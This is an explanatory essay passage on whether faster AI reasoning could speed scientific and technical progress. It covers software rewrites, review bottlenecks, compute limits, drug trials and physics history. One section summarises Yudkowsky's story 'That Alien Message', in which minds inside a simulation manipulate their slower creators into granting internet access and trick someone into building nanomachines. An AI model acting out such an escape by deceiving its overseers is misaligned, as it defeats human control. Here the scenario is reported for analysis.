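Software offers a similar test on a larger scale. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

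Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so his estimate is not independent. But the new version works well enough for Anthropic to use it in Claude Code, its programming tool, and Willison found evidence of it in his copy.

Claude had two sources of fast feedback. The first was the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors. The second was Bun's suite of more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. Bun's developers had written the tests in a separate language, TypeScript, so the tests could run on the new version unchanged.

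Checking still took longer than writing. At their fastest, the copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, they would have written the million or so lines added to the project in 13 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the first full version took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Running the full test suite and fixing the failures took roughly the last six days.

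Over those six days, the project's servers ran tests on 135 versions of the code, or about one an hour. Some tests took more than a minute, and the more demanding ones helped crash Sumner's machine several times. A much faster mind would have needed much faster testing to finish sooner.

The tests also missed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Sumner's team found and fixed them after the new version had passed every test. One fault came from an instruction that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust kept it in the version that developers use to look for errors but removed it from the finished program, so the fault appeared only there.

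A translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The test suite came from years of work on Bun, which Sumner began in 2021. Someone designing an entirely new program would first have to decide what counted as correct, and might need to have users try the program to find out.

### From writing code to releasing software

In most companies, people also have to review software before anyone can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before adding it to the main program.

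The company reached the goal after ten months. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average pull requests per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI caused only part of this increase, because other things at the company also changed. Comparing developers within the same calendar month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is their main result. Two other methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only 14% and 18%, though the researchers think these figures understate a benefit that grows with use.

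Reviewing did not keep up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

So the company kept its pace partly by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Other companies would probably gain less, because this one gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

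Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same kind of bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The gain shrank at each step from writing code to publishing a finished version:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Amount after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
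|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human effort that later steps still require. That is plausible, but some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may come from how output is measured. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because a long program can do the same job as a short one, and a single release can contain more improvements than it used to.

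They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but people's use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. Faster programming could leave more time to improve each app, but it would do little to help people find the good ones sooner.

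### Computing power as the limit on AI research

Feedback in AI research is slower than in mathematics but faster than in biology. The experiments run on computers, but many involve training a model, which can occupy a large number of chips for days or weeks. A fast AI doing this research could think of a thousand improvements in an afternoon but have enough chips to test only three. Its own thinking would also use chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

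Good researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments carefully or testing ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at full scale. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about σ% more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the combined research effort F:

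F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. If a company then adds labour without adding computing power, research effort grows as follows:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
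|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 3,200 |

If the stock of chips is fixed and the elasticity σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling however much labour the company adds, whereas there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above. The value of σ therefore determines whether very fast AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips.

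Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they treated computing power itself as the input, and −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

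Both results come from the same trends. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies bought so much of it that wages made up a smaller share of research spending. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of something else, so computing power looks like a good substitute for labour. But the largest models kept growing, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive even relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they need these large experiments. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

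The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong. A later estimate for OpenAI in the same year has almost the opposite proportions, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

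The higher estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but their own theory predicts a ceiling if the elasticity is 0.89 and none if it is 2.58. In software development, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it.

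People can limit AI research as well as chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for the case where AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. If σ, here the elasticity between tasks, is below 1, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is now human labour alone. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the people could do by themselves if AI can do half the tasks. If AI can do 90% of them, it is 100 times. The last few tasks that need a person therefore matter a great deal.

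### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model it would if the following product were greater than 1:

(return to research effort) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI).

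They estimate the return to research effort at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For the product to exceed 1, each additional index point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

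Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the real figure has been around 9% since AI coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, too low for acceleration to sustain itself. They call the calculation rough and say the 9% seems to be rising, so the threshold could be closer than the estimate suggests. Estimates of how much AI helps also vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, whereas Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four.

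Large gains on single tasks can also coexist with modest overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than others. They note that a process running at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

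They expect AI to help most with work such as making a finished model run faster, where checking an improvement takes few resources. They expect it to help less with designing new kinds of model, where checking takes many. Tests by AI companies suggest a similar difference between tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but had low success rates on complex debugging.

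### Skills that need practice in the world

AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would happen if AI systems improved themselves inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an isolated AI would get better at its own tests but would have no way to check whether it was getting better at anything else.

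Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers have left vast amounts of working code, so an AI can practise on the code itself. For most other work, people have left only descriptions and advice. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a large round of investment in a young company). He compares training on such material to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. An AI that learned more from each example would still have this problem, because many skills have no suitable examples.

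Reed gives two reasons why simulation would not fill the gap. The first is that researchers cannot build a reliable test for a skill they do not yet understand. Even in programming, he says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. The second is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until it is on sale, so no simulator can include their response.

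The racing drones, which beat human champions after training mostly in simulation, are a counterexample to the broadest version of Reed's argument. But a drone's flight follows known physical laws, and there are no comparably reliable laws for how a customer, a voter or an opponent in a negotiation will behave. The argument is therefore much stronger for skills that depend on other people's choices than for those that depend on well-understood physics.

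A machine might also learn general skills in a data centre and pick up the rest quickly once it was outside. Reed doubts this because he thinks a good method of learning can only be developed by testing it on varied, real problems. He points out that companies still build training exercises to fix individual weaknesses, and that each exercise takes an engineer about a week. Digital problems might still prove varied enough, since this evidence covers only how training has worked so far, and Reed describes part of his case as a guess.

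If he is right, AI systems would have to practise in the world, but they could still get that practice much faster than a person could. Ten thousand copies of a model could each make a half-hour sales call to a different customer at the same time, and the company could train the next version on all of the results. To learn how many of those customers would renew a one-year contract, the company would still have to wait a year.

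## What experiments contribute to scientific discovery

The company has to wait out the year because nobody can predict which customers will renew. Scientists also have to wait for results when they want to choose between theories that agree on everything measured so far, observe something no theory describes, create conditions that don't occur in nature, or find out how a complicated system behaves when they understand only its parts. Faster thinking helps more with some of these jobs than with others.

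### Choosing between theories

In the early 1960s physicists had an elegant kind of theory for forces, but it worked only if the particles carrying a force had no mass. The weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, has such a short range that its carriers had to be heavy. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several others showed that a field filling all of space could give such carriers mass. Higgs pointed out that the field should have its own particle, now called the Higgs boson.

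Other theorists later found ways to do without it. In "technicolor" theories, for example, a new strong force gives the carriers their mass. Precise measurements made the simplest of these theories unlikely, but theorists could adjust others to fit the data. The theories differed mainly about what would happen in collisions at energies that nobody had reached, so more thought about the old data could not show which was right.

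The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reached those energies. Only about one proton collision in three billion produced a Higgs boson, and only about one boson in 400 decayed into two photons, one of its clearest signs. In July 2012 two teams each announced a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. The teams also used the collisions to measure the particle's mass, which the theory had left open and which is about 133 times that of a proton. Theory still saved a great deal of work, because the teams could use it to determine which debris to search for.

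### Finding what no theory predicted

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his colleagues in Leiden cooled mercury to see how its electrical resistance changed near absolute zero. They found that the resistance vanished at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Some physicists had expected it to fall smoothly, and others had expected it to rise again. Nobody had predicted this effect, called superconductivity, and physicists had no satisfactory explanation for it until 1957.

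By 1973 physicists had found materials that superconducted at up to 23 degrees above absolute zero, and many thought the limit was about 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 degrees in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. A related compound reached 93 degrees the following year. Bednorz and Müller were searching oxides deliberately, whereas the Leiden discovery was an accident. But no accepted theory pointed to copper oxides, and physicists still disagree about why they superconduct.

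Chemists in Caen had already made such a compound and published its conductivity down to −100 °C. Bednorz read their paper, and he and Müller cooled the material much further. The paper came out in 1985 and Bednorz found it late that year, so a faster reader could have saved him a few months at most. Nobody had published measurements at the lower temperatures he and Müller reached, and no theory could predict the result.

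### Making things happen that nature does not

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking complained that philosophers treated experiments almost entirely as tests of theories. He argued that experimenters often create the phenomena they study. In 1879, Edwin Hall passed a current through gold leaf in a magnetic field and detected a small voltage across the leaf, at right angles to the current. Hacking held that this effect did not exist in pure form until people built equipment to isolate it.

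The same laws governed currents and magnets before the Hall effect was discovered in 1879. Hacking accepts that the effect would occur wherever the right arrangement existed without interference, but he thinks this never happens outside laboratories. If he is right, even a complete record of what happens in nature without human intervention would not include a clean example.

Theory can sometimes fill this kind of gap. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student, calculated that a current should flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier without any voltage. Philip Anderson and John Rowell observed the effect the next year. Josephson could predict it before anyone observed it because he had a well-tested theory of ordinary superconductors to calculate with, whereas nobody had one for copper oxides in 1986.

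### Testing a whole patient

Pelacarsen, a Novartis drug, lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. High levels are largely inherited, and people who have them suffer more heart attacks and strokes, so researchers had good reason to expect that lowering them would protect patients. In September 2026, Novartis announced the result of a trial in more than 8,000 adults. According to Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach*, the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) levels but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

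BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports an analysis in which 9.1% of patients on pelacarsen had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 10.4% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients who took their treatment without interruption, the rate was slightly higher on the drug, at 11% compared with 10.1% on placebo. This comparison is weak evidence because 35% of the drug group stopped early, and those who continued may have differed from those who stopped.

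Researchers therefore know that pelacarsen did not clearly help these patients, but they do not know why. A Citi analyst quoted by Bloomberg said the cause could be the drug's action, the trial's design or the whole idea of lowering lipoprotein(a). Faster thinking could produce more explanations, but deciding between them will take more data, including results from ongoing trials of rival drugs.

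### General relativity and the data behind it

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity is a strong example of what thought can achieve. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, and he made this the starting point for a new theory of gravity. The idea depends on all materials falling at the same rate, which experimenters had already established. By 1890 Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million. Einstein also required his theory to agree with special relativity, and with Newton's law where gravity is weak. He finished it in November 1915.

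A week before he presented the final equations, he used the theory to explain a discrepancy in existing data. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of them. General relativity adds a shift on each orbit of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so the total is 43. Astronomers already knew every quantity on the right-hand side, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

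General relativity also implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a calculation from Newton's theory gives. Two British expeditions photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun in May 1919. The best plates, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds, and less precise ones from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9, but the astronomers discounted this result because the images were out of focus. Strictly, this was an observation and not an experiment, and a faster mind would still have had to wait for the eclipse to make it.

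A thinker with a few good principles and some precise measurements can reach a theory that correctly predicts things nobody has seen. But Einstein had far more information than three frames of a falling apple, which Yudkowsky thinks would be enough for a superintelligence to arrive at relativity as a hypothesis.

### Theories that looked just as good

Choosing general relativity as the example hides how often similar reasoning failed, even for Einstein. In 1911 he calculated only half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. A German expedition set out to measure it during a 1914 eclipse, but the First World War broke out before the eclipse. Good photographs would probably have contradicted him. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published an earlier theory of gravity based on much the same principles. He and Michele Besso calculated that it added 18 arcseconds per century to the shift in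 Mercury's orbit, instead of the 43 needed to match observations, yet he kept the theory for another two years. He later spent about three decades trying to unite gravity with electromagnetism, but never found a theory that experiments confirmed.

Other people's theories met similar requirements. Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity, also from 1913, agreed with special relativity and predicted that all bodies fall at the same rate, but it also predicted that the Sun does not bend light. More than one theory satisfied the principles, so astronomers needed observations of Mercury and the eclipse to choose between them.

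In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. In 1859 he applied the same reasoning to Mercury and proposed a planet close to the Sun, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Before anyone looked, the argument for Vulcan seemed about as good as the argument for Neptune had been.

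Supersymmetry, which physicists developed in the 1970s, is a more recent example. It pairs every known kind of particle with an undiscovered partner. If the partners were light enough, they would explain why the Higgs boson is not far heavier, and one of them could make up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners soon after it began taking data in 2010, but it has found none. This counts against the versions that had made the theory most attractive, but it does not refute supersymmetry, because the partners may be too heavy for the collider to make.

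Experimenters did rule out another elegant theory. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that three of the four known forces are aspects of a single one. The simplest version implied that protons decay after about 10³¹ years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so around 30 should decay each year. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water in underground tanks and saw too few decays for that version to be right.

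### Whether thought experiments give new knowledge

Einstein's falling person is a thought experiment, a situation that someone imagines and reasons about instead of setting up. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning can reveal anything about nature that earlier experience did not already contain.

Galileo published an often-discussed thought experiment in 1638. Suppose heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo concluded that both stones fall at the same speed.

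James Robert Brown argues that Galileo's thought experiment produced new knowledge, since Galileo collected no new data and, in Brown's view, did not simply deduce the result from old data. Brown thinks that in a few cases like this the mind grasps a law of nature directly, somewhat as mathematicians are sometimes said to grasp truths about numbers. John Norton replies that a thought experiment is an argument with a picturesque story attached. Its premises come from experience or are assumptions, and it is only as reliable as they are. He adds that people can construct thought experiments with opposite conclusions, and that direct insight gives no way to tell which is right. Brown answers that people can also be mistaken about what they see, which does not mean that they cannot see.

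Norton's account fits Galileo's case better. The contradiction disappears if speed depends on what a body is made of instead of how much it weighs. If lead fell faster than wood, a lead ball tied to a wooden one could fall at a speed in between. Galileo's conclusion therefore needs the assumption that the material makes no difference, and only measurement can support that. Eötvös made such a measurement, and results from the French satellite MICROSCOPE, reported in 2022, showed that titanium and platinum fall alike to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

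A false premise can spoil even an excellent argument. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen used a thought experiment about two separated particles to argue that quantum mechanics is incomplete. They assumed that measuring one particle cannot affect the other at a distance. In 1964 John Bell calculated a limit on how closely the results for two such particles could match if both that assumption and their conclusion were right. Since 1972 experimenters have found matches closer than this limit, and most physicists now reject at least part of what the three men assumed.

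If Norton is right, a fast mind could use thought experiments to work out what its data imply, which might be a great deal, but it could not make up for a missing or mistaken premise. If Brown is right, it could learn somewhat more, although it would still need a way to catch its mistakes.

### How many drugs fail in people

The failure rate of good reasoning is easier to estimate in drug development than in physics, where nobody keeps a full list of the elegant theories that have been proposed. Before a company tests a drug in people, its scientists have reasons to expect the drug to work, and others can count how often they turn out to be right.

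The table shows the share of drug candidates that advance from each stage. The first set of figures comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reprinted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The second comes from a study of 9,704 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020, described in CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*.

| Stage | Main question | Move on, FDA | Move on, 2011–2020 |
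|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | about 33% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | no figure | 91% |

The two sets of figures differ sharply for Phase 3, but multiplying the stages together gives similar totals. The FDA's figures imply that 6 or 7% of candidates get through all three phases. The 2011–2020 rates give an overall approval rate of 7.9%, which *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* also uses. Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* puts the rate at around 12% and notes that it has changed little in decades. Roughly nine in ten candidates therefore fail.

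That is a rough measure of how badly reasoning predicts results. Companies also drop drugs because money runs out or a rival gets ahead, which makes the reasoning look worse than it was. But most of these drugs had already passed tests in cells and animals, and predictions from theory alone would presumably do worse.

### Whether AI-designed drugs fail less

The best-known early count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), examined drugs from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. The Phase 1 success rate is well above the industry's usual rate. The Phase 2 rate is close to the historical average that Jayatunga and colleagues used, and ten drugs is a very small sample. Even if the true rate were only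 29%, four or more of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests why the phases differ. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, for example whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that pass these tests. Phase 2 tests the idea that acting on a particular target in the body will help against the disease. Even a perfectly designed molecule fails if that idea is wrong, as may have happened with pelacarsen. AI may also not be responsible for all of the Phase 1 advantage. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics point out that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

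Newer figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than the others, but in Phase 2 they did about as well as the others. Too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of AI companies' programmes moved on from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. Roland's comparison is fairer because PYMNTS's sets AI companies against companies of every kind.

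By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, which met its main goals in Phase 3 and is due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Its success would be little evidence of whether AI can choose the right target. Takeda's research chief told Emirates 24/7 that researchers found the target by analysing human genetics, and that machine learning helped to "polish" the molecule.

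Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI both found the target and designed the molecule. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that a Phase 3 trial in 320 patients began in September 2026 and should end in late 2029. Insilico's chief scientist, Ren Feng, said AI drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate in patients, mainly because too few had completed late-stage trials. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, said there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

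BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates clinical trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several real trials before the results were known, and Emirates 24/7 reports that five of the first six were right. This is better evidence than explaining results afterwards, but somebody tossing a coin would get at least five out of six about 11% of the time. The wrong forecast was that pelacarsen would succeed. BioinvestGPT's co-founder said that the model had not accounted for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein, which the company learned only after the real trial had failed. BioinvestGPT also predicts that zasocitinib will fail in two trials for bowel diseases, while Takeda's research chief says he has "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism. Both trials were due to report by the end of 2026.

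## What existing data can and cannot establish in principle

BioinvestGPT's co-founder blamed the wrong forecast for pelacarsen on a detail the company's model left out. Faster computing would not have supplied that detail. On other questions, people may already have all the data they need but not have worked out what it implies. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount by working out such implications, because ordinary data contains far more information than people use.

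### Twenty bits for one in a million

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the possibilities, so 20 of them can single out one hypothesis from 2²⁰, or just over a million. In general, picking one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits. A three-megabyte photograph holds 24 million bits, over a million times the 20 bits in this example.

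But 20 bits is a lower bound, because it assumes that every bit is relevant to the question. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 13.3 bits are enough to identify one, but no photograph of the gardener's balcony will reveal the PIN of his bank card, however sharp it is.

Most useful data bear on a question only weakly. If each yes-or-no answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

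1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The number of answers needed to pick one hypothesis from a million therefore rises steeply as the answers become less reliable:

| Chance that each answer is right | Bits per answer | Answers needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 690 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | about 69,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

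One patient's outcome in a drug trial is weak evidence of whether the drug works. Around 90% of patients in the pelacarsen trial had no heart attack, stroke or similar event, whichever treatment they received, so Novartis needed more than 8,000 patients to test the drug. A faster mind could use more of the information in the results, but it could not extract more than they contain.

### Yudkowsky's alien message

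Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* in 2008 to show how much a clever and patient civilisation might achieve with very little data. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256. Seen from Earth, one star changes each second, and people treat the changes as a string of bits.

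After 16,384 bits the string begins to repeat itself approximately, and neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other. People conclude that the string is a picture 512 groups wide. The stars send about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half, then stop. After years of work, the two leading theories are that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space and that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid in which simple rules determine how each cell changes. To avoid theories that merely fit what everyone has seen, teachers show bright students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and test whether the students' theories predict the rest.

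A second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third picture, another ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

The senders are slow, rather dim beings who are probably running the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans persuade the beings to give them internet access, read a few of their physics papers, and trick somebody into mixing vials that produce tiny machines. Counted from when the beings start talking to the humans, this takes three days of the beings' time and half a billion years of the humans' time, so the humans run about 60 billion times faster.

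Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might not rank the theory above Newton's. He adds that it might guess relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. He does not claim that the frames would show relativity to be true. He also accepts that a new bit of information cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with.

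The story gives Kelly some support. After years of thought by most of the planet, two theories remained, and 128 new bits were enough to choose between them. Before the humans could build anything, they read about experiments the beings had carried out, and they still needed somebody to mix the vials.

### A physicist's reply

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, a computational physicist grants that the first few frames of a falling apple would teach a superintelligence a lot. From two frames, it might work out that the apple is a solid object turning in three dimensions, and from three, that things can speed up as they move. But the gains shrink quickly, and the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

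The frames also contain no visible sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, it would move each apple about 1.3 billionths of a metre, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (The post gives about a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic error, which slightly strengthens its point.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. On video, the apples fall side by side and show no attraction, which looks like evidence against Newton's law.

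To believe Newton's law of gravity anyway, the superintelligence would have to assume that an unseen object vastly heavier than the apples lies below the picture. It could explain the same frames more simply by assuming that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything equally. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s using a sensitive balance, a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The physicist also admits to tricking readers with the apple and grass shown in the post, which are computer graphics made without Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's.

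The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is smaller still. At the surface of a planet with mass M and radius R, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about

GM / (Rc²),

with G and c as in the formula for Mercury's orbit. For the Earth this is about 7 parts in 10 billion, which over a one-metre fall comes to less than a billionth of a metre. A webcam frame locates an apple to about one part in a thousand. Averaging N measurements reduces random error by a factor of √N, so matching the size of the correction would take about two trillion frames, or more than 2,000 years of video at 30 frames a second.

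A video of a falling apple would not be enough for a superintelligence to tell Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's. Slightly stronger Newtonian gravity would make the apple fall in almost the same way, and the superintelligence could not rule that out without knowing the Earth's mass in advance. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits, but practically none of them provide evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's.

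### What the physicist's critics said

The physicist took Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would think relativity fairly likely, which is more than he wrote. A commenter on the post pointed out that both theories predict nearly the same fall, so the frames do not favour Newton's theory either. How the two theories rank then depends on which is simpler. Einstein's equations fit on one short line for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. Newton's theory takes less computer code to simulate, but the commenter argued that this is a different kind of simplicity.

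The physicist conceded that relativity is a natural theory for someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of an apple would not show any of that. The commenter agreed that such knowledge matters and declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Another commenter noted that a hypothesis has to account for the actual pixels, so it needs "bridge rules" that connect the laws of physics to the picture through a planet, an apple and a camera. These rules may take many more bits to state than the laws do, so a reasoner that prefers short descriptions might choose odd laws with simple bridge rules over the true laws. Somebody replied that the laws and bridge rules together might fit into a few megabytes, which a short video could supply. Nobody in the discussion calculated how many of a video's bits would provide evidence about them.

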